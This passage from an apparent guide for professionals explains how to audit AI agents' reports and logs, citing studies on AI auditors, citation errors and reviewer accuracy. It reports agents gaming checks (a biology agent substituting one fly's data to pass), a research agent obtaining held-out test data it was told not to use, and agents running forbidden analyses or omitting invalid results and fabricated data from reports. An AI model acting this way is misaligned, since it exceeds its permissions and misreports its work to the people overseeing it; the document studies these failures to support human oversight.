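4. **Open the source.** Page 31 confirms that subsidiary A owes €40 million. The citation is genuine and the agent read it correctly, so an analyst who stopped here might be satisfied.
5. **Compare the documents needed with the documents opened.** The search in entry 14 returned five files, but the log shows the agent opening only one.
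6. **Look for a check.** No entry compares the total with another source.
7. **Redo the work.** The analyst opens the other four sets of accounts and adds up all five figures, which come to €320 million.

The analyst should then trace the error forwards, because other parts of the report may depend on it. Entry 23 used the wrong total to calculate the debt-to-earnings ratio, so the analyst has to correct the ratio and send the memo to the senior credit committee. The analyst should also recheck any sentence in the report that calls the group's borrowing moderate.

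The third and fifth steps expose the error. The fifth relies on the log being complete, so that a missing entry proves the agent did not open a file through that system. This step would not work with visible reasoning.

The trace would have been harder to follow if the agent had not used a tool for the multiplication. A language model can multiply 40 by five as it writes, in which case the log would have no entry 22. The analyst would find the €40 million input and the €200 million result, but no record of the calculation. That gap is a reason to distrust the figure, but only a reader who looks for the calculation would notice it. A firm can avoid the problem by requiring the agent to run every material calculation as code.

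### When the output looks right

In the lender's case the final figure was wrong, so somebody could have caught the error by recalculating the total. Passi and Singh describe an agent whose figures were close enough to pass that kind of check.

The agent worked on benchmark tasks in the computational biology laboratory that the researchers observed. In the experiment, a small LED light shone on fruit flies and a camera recorded their movement. Tracking software estimated each fly's speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's accepted method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the group.

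The agent's results fell within the allowed margin, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. When they reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

Checking the output could not have caught this, because the output was correct by the benchmark's standard. It still matters, because the next group of flies may not include such a convenient one. The lender's agent used the same method and got the wrong total. If all five subsidiaries had owed €40 million, the total would have been correct, and the lender might have kept using the agent until it handled a group whose subsidiaries owed different amounts.

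The laboratory's other case involves an error that is harder to detect, even with a full record. The agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. It had to combine the leg's speed with a second file that marked when the fly was walking, because the labels mean nothing when a fly is standing still or grooming. The lead researcher said the error can occur when data passes between Python, which counts the first frame as 0, and MATLAB, which counts it as 1. If the agent does not adjust for this, every label shifts by one frame.

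The code then runs without an error message, and the plot still looks plausible because the legs alternate and the walking periods appear in roughly the right places. But each label describes the wrong moment. A log would show that the agent read both files and combined them, as it should have. The reviewer would have to know that the two languages count differently and notice that the correction is missing. Comparing one frame's label with the video is a more direct test.

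A credit analyst can miss the error when an agent assigns quarterly revenue to the wrong quarter, because the figures are all genuine and the chart keeps its shape. Comparing one quarter with the published accounts would reveal the error faster than reading the log.

### The cost of reading a log

Few people can read a whole log for every report. Passi and Singh illustrate this with Magentic-One, a team of five agents that divide up planning, coding, running code, reading files and browsing the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

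The example comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). The agents answered incorrectly. The correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu, which a person could confirm with a list of birthplaces and a map in much less than half an hour. Epperson and colleagues chose the question because Magentic-One consistently failed it, so the log may be longer than one from a successful run. A second question, about a baseball player's statistics, produced 71 messages totaling 6,368 words.

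In interviews, five Microsoft developers who had built such systems said they saved all the messages to one text file and read through it afterwards to find where the work had gone wrong. They found the long exchanges hard to follow, although they understood the software far better than a lawyer or clinician would.

A better display of an agent's actions may speed up review without necessarily making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found its basic record of actions cumbersome to check. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Being more confident but no more accurate could make things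 worse for a professional who has to sign the work.

This is a good reason to read a log selectively. The analyst in the lender's case needed only five of the 92 entries and found them by starting with one important figure.

### AI auditors with and without the record

Reviewers can also reduce their reading by having a second AI system search the record. Experiments with AI auditors give the clearest evidence of how much a record helps, because researchers can run the same auditor with and without it.

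Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems that carry out research and write it up as a paper. Both sometimes invented their own data or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning this in the paper. The researchers then asked an AI auditor to judge, yes or no, whether a piece of research contained a methodological flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

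*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that saves a checkpoint after every request it sends to one of its component agents. Each checkpoint holds the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with a human-readable version. The system also keeps every version of the code, labelled by stage. An "audit agent" can search these records to answer a scientist's questions. In its standard form, it can read the records but not change them.

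The researchers tested the audit agent on a project to classify stars whose brightness varies. They took 50 claims from the final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by inflating a result, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened. They did this five times with different selections. The auditor had to mark each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. A corrupted claim counted as caught only if the auditor marked it "misrepresented".

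They scored the auditor with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were corrupt, and recall is the share of corrupt claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An auditor that flagged 24 of the 25 corrupt claims and one sound claim would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.96. One that flagged four corrupt claims and one sound claim would have a precision of 0.8 but a recall of only 0.16, and its F1 would be 0.27 because F1 is low when either measure is low.

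The strongest auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record GPT-5.6-Sol must have left most of the corrupt claims unflagged. The test counted "uncertain" as a miss, but it may be the correct answer when a reader has only the report, which often isn't enough to know whether a figure is right.

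### How a badly organised record hides errors

Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other research systems, whose records also contained the evidence but organized it less well. Kosmos stores its work in 50 separate bundles of notebooks and files, while the other system, a general coding agent, left everything in one growing folder. Auditors caught fewer of the corrupted claims in both systems' records, and the drop was larger for the two weaker auditor models. The result held after the researchers adjusted for how difficult the errors were.

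The misses show what went wrong:

- In Kosmos, a report had raised the share of stars with data in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary of the data did not give the true figure and merely pointed to another file.
- Also in Kosmos, a report had lowered the rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors caught it. The true value was in the output of a notebook but not in the main table of results.
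- The coding agent's report had dropped a warning that the same data had served both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence lay scattered across separate experiments.
- In seven of nine audits, the auditor caught inflated scores for rare types of star. The coding agent's summaries mixed results from different versions of the model, which made the right figure hard to identify.

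A professional's working papers can fail in the same ways. If a folder holds four drafts of a debt schedule and none is marked final, the correct total may be there with no way to tell which one it is.

A firm should not expect the same 0.965 score on its own reports. DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the test, and every error in it was a mismatch between the report and a record that had the correct information. In the lender's case, the log and the report both give the total as €200 million, so an auditor would have to notice that the report presents an estimate as a fact, or that the method was wrong, which is harder than spotting an altered number.

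Half of the claims in the test were also corrupt, whereas the lender's report has one wrong claim in 200. An auditor that wrongly flagged 2% of sound claims would raise about four false alarms in that report alongside the one real error. An analyst could still check a list that short. A separate problem is that the auditor might make the same mistakes as the agent it audits.

### People with an audit agent

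Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people. They had DiscoveryAgent's work on predicting the effects of protein mutations written up as a research paper, and then inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. AI models proposed 75 errors, and the researchers kept 36 after removing the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time allowed.

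Eight people, split at random into two groups of four, reviewed the same paper for up to an hour. One group had the paper, the code and keyword search, but no AI tools. The other group also had the checkpoints and an audit agent they could question.

| | Paper and code only | With the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
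| Share of the 36 inserted errors found | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

People with the audit agent found 14 times as many inserted errors, but each still missed about nine in ten. Even if no two of them found the same error, the four together found at most 14 of the 36, so the group missed at least 22.

The study's design partly explains the low rate. Finding 36 errors in an hour would mean finding one every 100 seconds, and the researchers had removed the easy ones. But the participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, unlike a professional reading a routine report.

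The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the record. The assisted group had both the record and an AI system, while the other group had neither, so some of the gain may come from the AI help alone. Four people per group is also too few for a precise estimate. The experiment does show that a reviewer given the code and an hour, with no help searching it, can find almost nothing. Only one of the four unassisted reviewers found any of the inserted errors, and that person found just one.

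The participants' judgment still mattered. In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency in the paper. The participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper's number, and the audit agent accepted that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the claim.

An audit agent also found an error that nobody had planted. The researchers had told DiscoveryAgent not to obtain the data reserved for its final test, but it had downloaded some. The audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint at the end of round five, tightened the controls and ran the later rounds again. If they had had only the final paper, they would have had to either trust the whole project or discard it.

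### Invalid calculations that the report leaves out

An agent can also do something wrong and then keep it out of the report. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, a field with explicit rules about which analysis may follow which result. For example, engineers use a capability index to measure how well a process stays within its specifications. The index is valid only if the process is stable, so they must test stability first. Similarly, an auditor can no longer rely on a company's internal control once it fails a test.

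The benchmark tested thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on pairs of situations from the same point in the same task. The preliminary check had passed in one and failed in the other. The models took the right next step 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. When they got the next step wrong after a failed check, they usually went ahead with the analysis that the result had ruled out.

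Many of the agents had the information they needed. In 174 cases, the log records that the agent calculated a check correctly, the check failed, and the agent then ran the forbidden analysis. A reviewer could find this pattern by listing the failed checks and reading what the agent did after each one.

Quality-control experts examined 32 cases in which an agent had taken the wrong route. In 17, the agent reported a conclusion that the evidence did not allow or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, it left the invalid result out of the report or used an acceptable substitute. Weighting their full sample to represent all the tasks, the experts estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%).

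A firm that rejected every report with a forbidden calculation in its log would have rejected 15 reports that avoided the invalid conclusion. If it had read only the reports, it would have seen 17 conclusions without the failed checks that undermined them. It makes sense to find the failed check in the log, then see whether the report relies on what came after it.

Clearer instructions helped some models. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's success rate after a failed check rose from 23% to 79%, but it also became more likely to stop when it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50%. These rates may not carry over to other fields. In a smaller set of genetics tasks with more explicit instructions, three models made the right decision after 62 of 72 failed checks. Nine of the ten errors came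 after a correctly calculated warning.

### What no log shows

The credit analyst knew that the group had five subsidiaries, so she could see from the log that the agent had not opened four files. A clinician has no complete list of relevant trials to check the log against. If an agent searches for a drug under its current name, and the trial that found liver damage used an older one, the log will show a sensible search and no report of liver damage. To notice the omission, the clinician would have to think of the older name unprompted.

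Some work also happens outside the system that keeps the log. Ding and colleagues cite a manual edit and a tool call that bypasses the recording software. If an analyst corrects a figure in the finished memo, the log may not record the change, and a later reader could wrongly attribute the new figure to the agent.

An agent's reasons are harder to recover than its actions. Passi and Singh found that users often cannot tell from the available records why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy. An explanation stored in the log is no more reliable than any other visible reasoning.

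Reviewers also cannot establish from a log alone that a method meets professional standards. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as one family. An audit later revealed this rule, which undermined the conclusion of that round of work. A reader without a biologist's knowledge of gene names could have traced every step, found the procedure consistent, and missed the error.

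The record of human approval has a similar limit. It can show that a named person clicked "approve" at 10:14 and which version of the plan was on the screen, but not whether that person thought about it. Timing gives only a weak clue. Nobody reads a ten-page plan in four seconds, but a gap of 20 minutes could be careful study or a telephone call. A firm could ask reviewers to note what they compared and what they found, such as "checked debt against all five sets of accounts". Reviewers can write such a note carelessly too, but somebody else can later check it against the same accounts.

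## Checking the finished report

A client, court or credit committee acts on the report and may never see the audit trail. The responsible professional therefore has to check the report itself before anyone relies on it.

### The order of work

Few professionals have time to check everything. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, a study from March 2026, spent more than 400 expert hours on 944 claims from research agents' reports, including repeat checks. That is about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, the 200 claims in the lender's report would take more than 80 hours. A reviewer who may have to stop early should start with the claims that matter most:

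1. **Rank the claims by consequence.** Start with those that would change the decision if they were wrong.
2. **Confirm that the source exists.** Open the link, or look up the case, trial or filing in an independent database.
3. **Confirm that the source supports the claim.** Read the passage, and compare its subject, date and qualifications with the sentence in the report.
4. **Recompute the figures.** Take the inputs from the original documents rather than from the report.
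5. **Search for contrary evidence.** Look for facts that would make the conclusion wrong.
6. **Compare the conclusion with the question.** Use the question as the professional first wrote it.

Huang and colleagues ranked claims on a five-point scale. A claim scores 5 if the report's main conclusion fails without it, and 4 if the conclusion is much weaker without it. Background details score 2, and irrelevant text scores 1. In their example allocation, 75% of the checked claims come from the top two levels. They also checked more of the claims that an automatic tool had flagged as doubtful.

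A professional checking the report should rank its claims by how much they affect the decision, which may not match their prominence in the argument. For example, a limitation date in a footnote can determine whether a client may sue. Choosing how many of the ranked claims to check is a separate step.

Listing each claim beside its citation helps with the second and third checks. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes software that splits reports into such pairs before testing them, because one paragraph can contain both good and bad citations.

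| Check | Errors it can find | Result in the lender's report |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the claims | None directly | The group debt figure comes first, because it decides which committee sees the loan |
| Source exists | Source errors, if the source is invented | Passes: the accounts are genuine |
| Source supports the claim | Source errors; scope errors, if the source covers the wrong date or place; misreports of what a source found | Fails: the accounts show €40 million for one subsidiary, not €200 million for the group |
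| Recompute | Method errors, and misreported figures | Fails: the total is €320 million and the ratio is 4 |
| Contrary evidence | Omissions | Fails: two unread sets of accounts show debts of €100 million each |
| Conclusion and question | Scope errors | Passes: the report does address group debt |

False claims about what the agent did, such as saying it reconciled bank statements it never opened, are the hardest errors to find from the report alone. A reviewer can usually find them only in the audit trail.

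### Sources that do not exist

In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web links cited by ten commercial systems, two of them research agents and eight of them chatbots with web search (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). If a link did not open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy.

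Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Links tested | Did not open | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
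| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |

These systems all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since appeared. The "never existed" figures are estimates, because a real page that the archive never copied would count as invented. Still, the differences between systems are large. Gemini's research agent cited the most links, about 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones, so a long reference list does not mean the references are real.

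Rates also vary by subject. In a second test, on expert questions from 32 fields, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not open, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Claude's answers on healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of links did not open.

Software can do most of this check. Rao and colleagues built a link checker and let these three models use it to correct their own answers, which cut the share of dead links to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged. So a firm would do better to run a link checker on the finished report than to trust the agent to do so. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors, and a person has to open those.

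A link checker is less useful for court judgments, which lawyers cite by name and number and have to look up in a legal database. Waiting for better models is not a safe alternative, because *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found no consistent fall in the rate of invented legal citations. By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, which corresponds to the second and third checks.

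### Sources that do not support the claim

A working link proves only that a page exists. For a consulting task about delivery riders in India, Claude Opus 4.6 cited a Chinese data sheet for an electronic component and two programming questions about reading data files. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, note that all three pages are real, so a link checker would have passed them.

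A reader who opens a cited source can easily tell if it is irrelevant, but it is harder to notice that a relevant source lacks the claimed fact. One report in DeepFact stated that the PILLAR trial had found in 2024 that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. It cited a genuine press release about the drug from its maker, but the release did not mention the trial or the 75% figure. The trial was not due to finish until December 2025.

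In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced such mistakes in three open-source multi-agent systems to the part of the system that made them. In these systems, searchers extract text from web pages, researchers turn it into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

The researchers first measured citation recall. Of the sentences that need a citation, this is the share that the cited sources support. On 20 research questions, recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. AI-Q used a leading model to assemble its reports and MS-Agent used GPT-5, while TrajectoryKit ran entirely on gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model. Commercial products may do better or worse.

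Most of the errors arose late in the work. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. So even if the agent's notes are good, a reviewer still has to compare each sentence in the final report with its source. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* studied about 1,000 reports from 2025 systems and also found more failures in writing (over 39%) than in retrieval (over 32%).

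The type of error affects what the reviewer should do next. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were statements that the agent's material did not support. In the rest, the agent had supporting material, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no source. A failed citation in an AI-Q report therefore means the claim is unverified, but the right source may still exist. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements. The orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source, so a reviewer can't take a precise figure as evidence that the claim is accurate.

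Sentences that combine several sources also deserve more suspicion. When agents summarised one document at a time, they made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences tested. AI-Q's searcher summarised several search results together and made mistakes in 62.0%.

These labels come from an AI judge, GPT-5 mini, which matched the human verdict on 38 of 50 sentences. The human judges took about ten minutes per sentence, even with the agent's material in front of them.

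A simple precaution is to tell the agent not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, this instruction raised AI-Q's citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% without making its reports worse. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be smaller.

Lawyers need to check more than whether a source's wording matches the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. A genuine judgment that states the right rule may still be useless if a higher court has overturned it.

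AI tools are less reliable at checking whether a source supports a claim than at testing links. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight AI judges on this task and found F1 scores from 0.65 to 0.75, with no statistically clear winner. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the planted misrepresentations of what a case held, but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

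### Figures that are right in the wrong place

Finding a figure in the agent's files is not enough to verify it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) traced 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the reported number would have accepted 87% to 95% of them.

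The same mistake is easy to make with company accounts, where the parent, the group and each subsidiary report their own earnings. An analyst who finds "€80 million" in the accounts should also check which company the figure belongs to, which year it covers and how the accounts define it.

Recalculating from the report's own inputs can also be falsely reassuring, because the inputs themselves may be wrong. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on private equity and investment banking tasks. In a lending task, agents made no arithmetic errors in calculating how much a company could borrow, but they started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In another task, they applied the terms of a drug royalty correctly to a sales forecast that left out an entire sales channel. Repeating the arithmetic would have confirmed both results, just as it would confirm that €200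 million divided by €80 million is 2.5 in the lender's report.

The reviewer has to go back to the original documents, which is sometimes impossible. Ding and colleagues found that code had been released for 83% of the 24 research systems they examined, but the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Professionals can check a report more easily when they hold the client's files. If they cannot rebuild a material figure, the report should not present it as established.

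A number can also fail a check and still be correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a tool that confirms a number only when the surrounding text points to the right source. Human reviewers agreed with 78 of its 85 confirmations, but they also found support for 57% of the unconfirmed numbers in one sample and 72% in another. It therefore makes sense to have a person check the numbers the tool can't confirm.

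### Missing evidence and the wrong question

The second, third and fourth checks start from something in the report, so none of them is designed to find what the agent left out. A claim can also match its source and still be out of date. Huang and colleagues discuss the claim that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events. Research from 2011 supports it, but later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A clinician who read only the earlier research would have confirmed the claim.

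Agents often give only one side of a disputed question. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of debate questions, depending on the research agent. Those agents were 2025 products, but newer agents' coverage is still incomplete. In November 2026, *DRBench Pro* compared agents' reports with detailed lists of the points they should cover. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, covered 57%. The remaining 43% is not a rate of harmful omissions, because the lists came from Wikipedia and many of the missing points may not matter to a particular reader.

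AI reviewers struggle with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important text. In tests run between March and June 2026, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so somebody would have had to sort through about 50 per paper.

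A reviewer should therefore search for omissions directly:

- **Search for the opposite conclusion.** If the report finds a drug safe, search for its name together with "liver damage".
- **Use a list that the agent did not make.** A company register lists subsidiaries, a trial register lists studies, and a legal database shows later cases that criticise a judgment.
- **Run the same request again.** *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that identical requests produced very different reports, and that combining several runs roughly doubled the literature covered. A source that appears in only one run deserves a look.

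The final check catches reports that answer the wrong question. A lawyer who asked what the law was in March 2023 should check that the conclusion applies to that date, because every citation may be genuine and still describe today's law.

The reviewer should also check whether the report's conclusion follows from its facts. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tasks, choosing a different closing date for an acquisition would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several agents noticed that the buyer could choose the date, but none of the leading models found the saving in any attempt.

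### How often agents fail at professional tasks

Asthana and colleagues tested all these weaknesses together in May 2026, with 70 management consulting tasks. Each task came with two to four files with deliberate traps. Some traps imitated ordinary human mistakes, such as a footnote that contradicts the text or two tables in different units. Others were designed so that a shortcut, such as taking a simple average instead of the required weighted one, would give a wrong answer.

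Former consultants from leading firms scored each response from 0 to 3 on five criteria and applied about 15 pass-or-fail checks. An acceptable response needed an average score of at least 2.5, no zeros, and a pass on at least 80% of the checks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research met this standard in 15.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research each met it in 12.9%. In 45 of the 70 tasks, none of the three met it.

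The zeros give a rough picture of the kinds of error, because the criteria match those kinds only approximately and the table leaves out the fifth criterion, which covers format.

| What scored zero | Nearest kind of error | o3-deep-research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of facts and citations | Source error | 7 of 70 | 22 of 70 | 16 of 70 |
| Soundness of the reasoning | Method error | 7 of 70 | 8 of 70 | 12 of 70 |
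| Calculations and other operations | Method error | 7 of 70 | 16 of 70 | 16 of 70 |
| Relevance to the question | Scope error | 7 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 14 of 70 |

An AI model classified the graders' comments on 27 of Claude's 70 responses as indicating that Claude had not read the supplied files. A reviewer can check for this quickly by looking in the report for a fact that appears only in the client's documents.

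Newer models still make many mistakes on long tasks. Hahn and colleagues tested models on 21 tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average, and graded the work on each task against about 84 criteria. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly lower, but the differences among these four models were not statistically significant.

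This does not mean that 42% of the statements in a report are wrong, because one wrong input can fail many criteria, and some criteria concern the steps the agent took. It is more useful for a reviewer to know that these agents could usually do the calculation but had not checked the numbers that went into it.

### How well specialists find false claims

All these checks depend on a person recognising an error. Huang and colleagues tested this with PhD students in fields such as public health, education and environmental engineering. Each had published research on the topics they checked.

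Each specialist wrote six research questions, and three research systems, built on OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-32B, produced the reports. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 claims in each, using the wider literature as well as the cited sources if they wished. They checked fifteen reports in total, so there were probably only five specialists, too few to give a precise estimate for experts in general.

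The researchers hid 143 test claims, 23 sound and 120 false, among the others. They created the false ones by changing sentences in the reports to imitate errors they had seen agents make. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers. In another, they changed "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. In a third, they called a factor associated with better test scores the primary factor.

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Someone who marked every claim false without reading it would have scored 84%, because most of the claims were false. The specialists evidently accepted many false claims as true.

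The overall score does not reveal exactly how many false claims they missed, but it sets limits:

- If they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 false claims and missed 56, or 47%.
- If they judged all 23 sound claims wrongly, they caught 87 false claims and missed 33, or 28%.

Reviewer sensitivity is the probability that a reviewer who examines a wrong claim recognises it as wrong. Here it was between 53% and 73%. The lower end is more likely, since specialists are unlikely to reject every sound claim.

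### Judging an AI verifier's evidence

The specialists then went through three more rounds. In each, they saw an AI verifier's verdicts on the same claims, with its evidence. They compared each verdict with the existing one and decided which was better supported. The researchers told them that both the specialists and the AI made mistakes, but not how good each verifier was.

Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The verifiers also improved each round. The first was a general agent running on GPT-4.1, and the second and third used the researchers' own tool, DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 and then GPT-5.

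Huang and colleagues also published a table of how the decisions changed. Its correct outcomes add up to the first-round score, so the table apparently covers only that round. The number of claims below is calculated from the percentages.

| Specialist at first | AI verifier | Specialist afterwards | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right: corrected by the AI | 22.4% | 32 |
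| Right | Wrong | Right: resisted the AI | 13.3% | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong: neither found the error | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong: rejected a correct verdict | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong: misled by the AI | 2.8% | 4 |

The AI corrected the specialists eight times as often as it misled them. The specialists also usually resisted bad advice, keeping the right answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had it and the AI did not.

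The 16 claims that both got wrong are more worrying, because the specialists corrected none of them. Agreement between a person and an AI verifier is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In the lender's case, an analyst and a verifier might both confirm the €40 million in the cited accounts and accept the citation. A different kind of check, such as adding up all the accounts, is more likely to find what both missed.

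Some of the improvement may not have been due to the AI, because the specialists saw the same claims up to four times and no comparison group rechecked them without a verifier. The later rounds were efficient, though, raising accuracy by 30 percentage points in about a third of the specialists' total time. At the end, 13 of the 143 claims were still wrong.

The order of the work may also have mattered. The specialists judged every claim themselves before they saw the AI's verdict, and these results do not show that reading the verdict first works as well. It is safer for professionals to write down their judgment of the most important claims before opening the verifier's results.

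The verifier's evidence needs checking as well. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers. One found that Gemini 3.0 had misquoted an author and then criticised the misquotation. Another found that an AI reviewer had apparently missed a figure in the supplementary material.

### Whether the results apply to client work

A practising auditor or lawyer could fairly object that the specialists were answering research questions, that the researchers had planted most of the test errors, and that no client was waiting. But not all of these conditions make the results too pessimistic.

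Apart from the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims tested in the same reports were unsupported. The sample favoured important and doubtful claims, so the rate across whole reports was probably lower. The reports also came from 2025 systems. Even so, specialists checking real reports would have had plenty of genuine errors to find.

The subject matter probably made the task harder than much client work. A scientific claim can take hours to check because the evidence is spread across many papers, while an analyst with all five sets of accounts can add up the debt in minutes. Reviewer sensitivity may well be higher for facts like these, but it may be no higher for questions of judgment, such as whether a borrower's forecast is realistic.

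The specialists worked under mostly favourable conditions. They chose the reports they felt surest about, knew that the batch contained hidden tests, and had to pass those tests to receive full pay. A professional with a deadline and a dozen other files would probably check less carefully.

The consulting and finance benchmarks show that agents make similar mistakes with the kind of documents clients supply. Neither measured how many of those mistakes a reviewer would catch. DeepFact did, but in a different kind of work.

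A firm can narrow the gap by testing its own reviewers. It could change a few figures or citations in copies of old reports, mix the altered copies with unaltered ones, and record which errors its reviewers find. Planting an error takes much less expertise than finding one, because the person who plants it knows the right answer.

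## How much to check, and why qualified reviewers miss errors

After ranking the claims in a report, professionals have to decide how many to check. The right number depends on how often they recognise a wrong claim. Experiments show that doctors can be much less likely to recognise a wrong answer when it comes from an AI system.

### The chance of catching one error

To catch a particular error, a reviewer has to examine the claim that contains it and recognise that the claim is wrong. If the reviewer picks claims at random:

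*chance of catching the error = share of claims checked × reviewer sensitivity*

In the lender's report, the group debt figure is the only wrong claim out of 200. Suppose the analyst checks 40 claims at random and recognises 60% of the errors they look at, a sensitivity within the range that Huang and colleagues' results imply for specialists. The chance of catching the error is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Checking all 200 claims raises it to 0.6, the maximum for this analyst.

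A second reviewer can raise that limit. Suppose a colleague with the same sensitivity also checks every claim, and the two miss errors independently. The chance that both miss the debt error is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.84.

In practice, whatever misled the analyst may well mislead the colleague too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If both miss the same share of errors, *m*, it simplifies to:

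*chance that both miss the error = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)*

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. With *m* at 0.4, the results are:

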